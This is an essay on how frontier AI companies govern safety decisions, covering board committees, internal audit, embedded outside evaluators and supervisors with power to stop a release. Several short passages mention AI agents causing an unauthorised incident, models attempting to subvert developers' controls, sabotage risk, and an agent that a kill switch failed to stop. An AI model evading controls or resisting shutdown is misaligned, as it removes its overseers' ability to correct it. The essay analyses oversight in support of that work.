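If developers can run safety tests themselves, they can check a model every evening and fix faults while they are still easy to correct. This applies the safety team's expertise to work that the team would never have had time to review.

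But easier testing also makes it easier to report only the best of several results, so the safety team would still need to see every attempt. If a dangerous model fails a test 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a developer who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one pass. Developers might also train the model, deliberately or not, to do well on the test without making it safer, so the team should keep some tests that developers never see.

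The tool also needs a rule for when to involve an expert. When a model clearly fails a test, a developer can reasonably fix the fault and test again alone. A surprising pass is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the test may have missed the danger. If the tool sends surprising results to the safety team, the team stays involved in difficult questions and developers still get quick answers to routine ones.

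### Written arguments before a run

Safety cases could also bring safety staff into a project early. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training as part of development. Anthropic's old 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

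Such a document probably gives the safety team more influence the earlier people start writing it. If the training team writes 80 pages alone and submits them the day before a run, the safety team can do little more than approve or refuse. If the two teams start while they are still choosing the training data and setting the model's internet access, the safety team can respond to each gap in the argument by suggesting a change.

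If a safety researcher helps write the argument, a colleague from the central team should decide whether to approve it, and would need the original test results as well as the finished text. The company could also keep the early drafts and compare the first training plan with the approved one. If the argument grew from 20 pages to 80 while the plan stayed the same, the safety team probably influenced the document more than the training run.

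## Boards, auditors and outside evaluators as checks

A colleague from the central team can check a safety case, but she works for the same managers as the people who wrote it. Somebody also has to check those managers, including the chief executive who can overrule the head of safety. A company can give that job to a board committee, internal auditors or outsiders. How much they achieve depends on what they see, how far they rely on the company for money and staff, and what they can stop.

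### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission, under the control of a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for a set of undertakings. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can also require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI also agreed to draw up a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

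The committee appears to have a veto that the chief executive cannot override. The nonprofit's board could presumably reduce the committee's authority, but it would have to notify California first. If a head of safety loses an argument with the chief executive, the committee could therefore still intervene, but only if it hears about the dispute.

The scope of the veto is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security. A release clearly counts, but a decision to restart an internal evaluation might not.

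In these decisions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. When they weigh the harm of wrongly holding back a release, they should therefore ignore lost revenue but count the benefits that users miss, so the committee ought to be more cautious than the chief executive. The committee still has a financial reason to care about the company's value, because the nonprofit funds its charitable work from its stake in OpenAI, which is worth close to $200 billion.

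The two boards also overlap. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Directors who have approved a business plan on one board may find it awkward to block part of it on the other. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out OpenAI's promise to have two nonprofit-only directors within a year, by late October 2026.

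Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, may be the second. He joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September. If he stays off the company's board, he appears to satisfy Delaware's wording. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025.

An earlier section raised the worry that a post with a veto would go to somebody agreeable. Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board is a small piece of evidence against that. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

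### How the committee has used its power

For some time, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever delayed anything. In October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would not say whether the committee had held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

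Kolter testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information or data before a final review had ended up delaying a model many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

The informal delays may be more revealing than the two formal ones because they suggest that OpenAI's staff expected to have to satisfy the committee before a release. A veto can have this effect without being used. But Kolter does not say what changed during the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respected the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

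A committee that focuses on releases may also see little of what happens before them. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anybody had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI afterwards assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

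The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Under the California agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any dispute about how much that is. This should prevent the company from denying its overseer resources. However, the directors have to ask for them, and analysts on loan from the company would still depend on it for their next job.

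### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust can replace directors but cannot itself stop a model. Its power over the board has grown. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, said it could elect and remove some of the directors. It can now choose a majority of them. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company, which gives them less reason to worry about its value than OpenAI's nonprofit has to worry about OpenAI's.

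The trust has used its power to appoint directors, for example by putting Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, on the board in 2025. An appointment is weak evidence of what the trust would do in a dispute over a model. Replacing directors takes time, so the trustees would also need to learn of a dispute early. Kolter has a right to attend every meeting of OpenAI's company board. A trustee with a similar right at Anthropic would be more likely to hear an objection in time to act on it.

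### The case for internal audit

Part-time directors get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett argues that internal audit, the third of the three lines, would give directors a separate source of information. The head of risk tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that assessment is.

Suppose the head of safety reports that a new model lacks dangerous hacking skills. Auditors would ask which skills nobody had tested, whether the testers had also built the model, and whether laboratory results predict what users could make it do. They would not decide whether to release the model. They could also sit in on meetings where staff apply the company's safety framework, to see whether the prospect of a long pause was influencing anyone's judgement. An engineer whose manager has threatened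 to dismiss her for warning of a danger could report it to the auditors without making confidential information public.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might also benefit the company, citing Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak support for his argument, because internal auditors examine how a company manages risk and would not normally check the facts in a product demonstration.

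He also warns that senior managers often informally influence auditors who formally answer to the board. Auditors who want a career at the company face the same pressure as its risk staff. Studies associate internal audit with better financial results and less fraud, but they cover other industries and do not show that internal audit would detect a dangerous model.

The shortage of suitable people may be the hardest problem to solve. Auditors have traditionally specialised in finance, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. The specialists would probably find more problems, but many would be auditing their former teams. A cooling-off period would reduce this conflict of interest but worsen the shortage while it lasted.

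### Designing the audit

Few AI companies had described an internal audit function when SaferAI scored their frameworks in 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices a company would face in creating one.

Auditors can examine a model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way people make decisions about it. An audit of the model examines the danger most directly, but it is expensive and soon out of date. An audit of decision-making costs much less and disrupts less work, but can miss a technical failure. Before its data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

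An audit of decision-making would be a useful first step in addressing the problems in this report. Auditors could take 30 past releases and check whether each unresolved objection reached the person who made the final decision. Gomez and colleagues expect findings of this kind to stay valid longest, because authority within a company rarely changes. That may be optimistic for AI companies, since in 2026 alone OpenAI added a second governance framework, rearranged its preparedness work and began rewriting its main safety policy.

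The company then has to decide whether its own employees or an external firm should do the work. Employees know its systems and can see confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An external firm looks more independent, but it may also want to sell the company consultancy, and it knows less about the company. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, for example, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists.

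Auditors can conclude less when the company shows them less.

| Information | Examples | What auditors cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Work out who has the authority to decide |
| Procedural | System documentation, test methods | Judge whether the company has designed its controls well |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Find out whether staff follow the controls in practice |
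| Technical | Model weights, logs, detailed test results | Check the model itself, or test the surrounding systems thoroughly |

The material at the bottom of the table is the most sensitive, because a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. Companies can limit this risk without refusing access. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, read the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company still withholds something, the auditors should tell the board which conclusions they could not reach.

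It is also hard to audit AI companies often enough. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. Annual audits would therefore miss two or three releases each year. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of the time between releases. More frequent audits would take time from the safety staff reviewing the next model, so it would make sense to automate checks of logs and access controls and keep interviews for annual audits and serious incidents.

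OpenAI would also have to choose which directors receive the results. Its undertakings to California require the company's board to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, which would be the conventional choice. But the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is the body that can halt a release, so safety auditors should report to it as well.

### Evaluators inside the company

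Outside organisations have tested AI companies' models for several years, usually on terms the companies set. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access employees have, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

OpenAI started its programme of embedded assessments on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the participants as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether models have tried to do so in tests or during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will look at how to monitor and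 debug training runs.

Apollo's work covers some of what OpenAI's board committee may not see. Apollo gets access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of behaviour that the monitors flagged, and computing power to run its own tests. A team reviewing that material in May might have asked about the unauthorised traffic sooner than OpenAI's engineers did.

This access is still more limited than an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.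 That condition may discourage employees from reporting awkward facts.

OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangement and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when assessors know whom to ask for, but less when they have not heard of a problem. Casual conversation and internal messages tend to reveal such problems, and the health physicists in Huising's study learned a great deal this way.

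Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens the evidence. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so, but they would not know whether the missing information concerned a misunderstanding or a serious failure.

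thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations, but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. The pilot may still teach both sides how to handle secrets and disputes, and it would be easier to expand than to replace. The test will be whether a second phase removes the restrictions on talking to staff.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Anthropic had compared its planned evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing a month before OpenAI's programme began, replied that a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can move from a question to a warning and then to an order. Wider access would not have answered their criticism, because they regard an evaluator with full access but no independent funding or power to act as an auditor, whose work comes after the training run.

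One proposal would place a supervisor inside each leading laboratory, paid from a fund that all the participating laboratories pay into and an independent body administers. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If the company still disagreed, the supervisor could stop any action on a short, published list, including starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

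The distinction between auditing and supervision is useful, but Rosenbacke and colleagues give too little credit to evaluators who cannot stop anything, because someone else may be able to act on their findings. OpenAI's board committee can halt releases but has no known staff, while the embedded assessors have staff and access but cannot halt releases. If the assessors could take an urgent finding directly to the committee and require it to meet within two days, the two together would do much of a supervisor's job. This arrangement would not be fully independent, because the committee would still belong to a nonprofit that owns part of the company.

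The authority to stop an AI system is useful only if the system can be reliably shut down. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises an essay by David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years. He cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that their plan depends on reliable shutdown and monitoring, which they leave to others.

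### Decision records and two clocks

Most of what Rosenbacke and colleagues are asking for now does not require a supervisor. They want companies to publish more about their decisions, which one company could do alone without slowing down or revealing how its models work.

The proposed decision record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would get a summary. Once a supervisory body existed, it would keep the full version and the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without suffering for it. AI agents need entries too, because an agent can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires,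 and an expiry date.

The second proposal is to publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a company builds a model every 100 days and its one review team needs 110 days to check each. The first check ends 110 days after the model is ready, and the delay grows by 10 days with each later model. The tenth check ends 200 days after its model is ready, by which time the company has built two more. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this unfinished work review debt. They want each company to specify in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step can begin.

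The clocks would show a growing backlog but not its cause. In the example, a second review team in parallel would end the backlog, although each check would still take 110 days. Companies could also shorten a review by asking easier questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this kind of gaming and do not treat either number as a measure of safety. The figures would be most useful alongside a list of the questions reviewers left open.

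These proposals are untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from quarantine to the football referee, which they present as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work in AI. They disclose that three of them also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

### Who answers for an outside stop

Their first question to companies is who can say no and "who answers for saying yes", but it omits who answers for saying no. A supervisor who does not depend on the company for pay also loses nothing when its model is not in use. She would therefore tend to accept too little risk, as the head of safety did when she felt only a tenth of the cost of delay. Making her independent removes the bias that comes from being paid by the company, but it may strengthen her bias towards caution.

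Bank supervision suggests that people who oversee AI companies could be too timid. Switzerland's regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. Supervisors may find small interventions easy but a decisive one very hard, because it would cause visible disruption that they would have to justify.

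Rosenbacke and colleagues' plans for a later contract address part of this. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The company would have a fast right of appeal, and the supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, so that someone could review them. These rules would limit the damage from a bad stop. The independent body should also hold the supervisor accountable for a bad stop by asking her to state at the outset what evidence would end it, and later publish what losses the delay caused and what it achieved.

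The common fund prevents a laboratory from punishing its own supervisor by withholding her pay, but its rivals, who also contribute, would gain if she ordered a stop, so they should have no say in her appointment or in an appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest that stops ordered by outsiders should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed up. This would reduce the disadvantage of joining early, although a developer that never signed could continue while the others waited.

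### Legal and voluntary duties

In its agreement with California, OpenAI accepted more specific duties about who can stop a release than any of the other companies has. Disputes over the agreement go to a court in San Francisco. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. That report would be a good place to disclose how often the Safety and Security Committee intervened, but the agreement does not require this.

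The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to more companies and leaves them more choice. Gomez and colleagues explain that its eighth commitment requires signatories to assign and document responsibility for assessing how well they manage severe risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can use internal auditors, outsiders or both. The code also commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture, for instance by letting staff challenge decisions and protecting people who raise concerns. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a company has named someone responsible, but culture is harder to inspect. For example, Robinson thought OpenAI tended to fix safety problems only after they had emerged, which an organisation chart would not have shown.

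A legal duty can lead a company to promise less, as OpenAI's documents illustrate. Not For Private Gain notes that the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, the company says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These are sensible subjects, and critics can hold the companies to what they signed.

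OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord. thezvi is concerned that the company mentioned the accord and not Altman's earlier, more demanding promise of employee-level access. If OpenAI ended the assessments after Apollo's four months, nobody could use the accord to make it continue.
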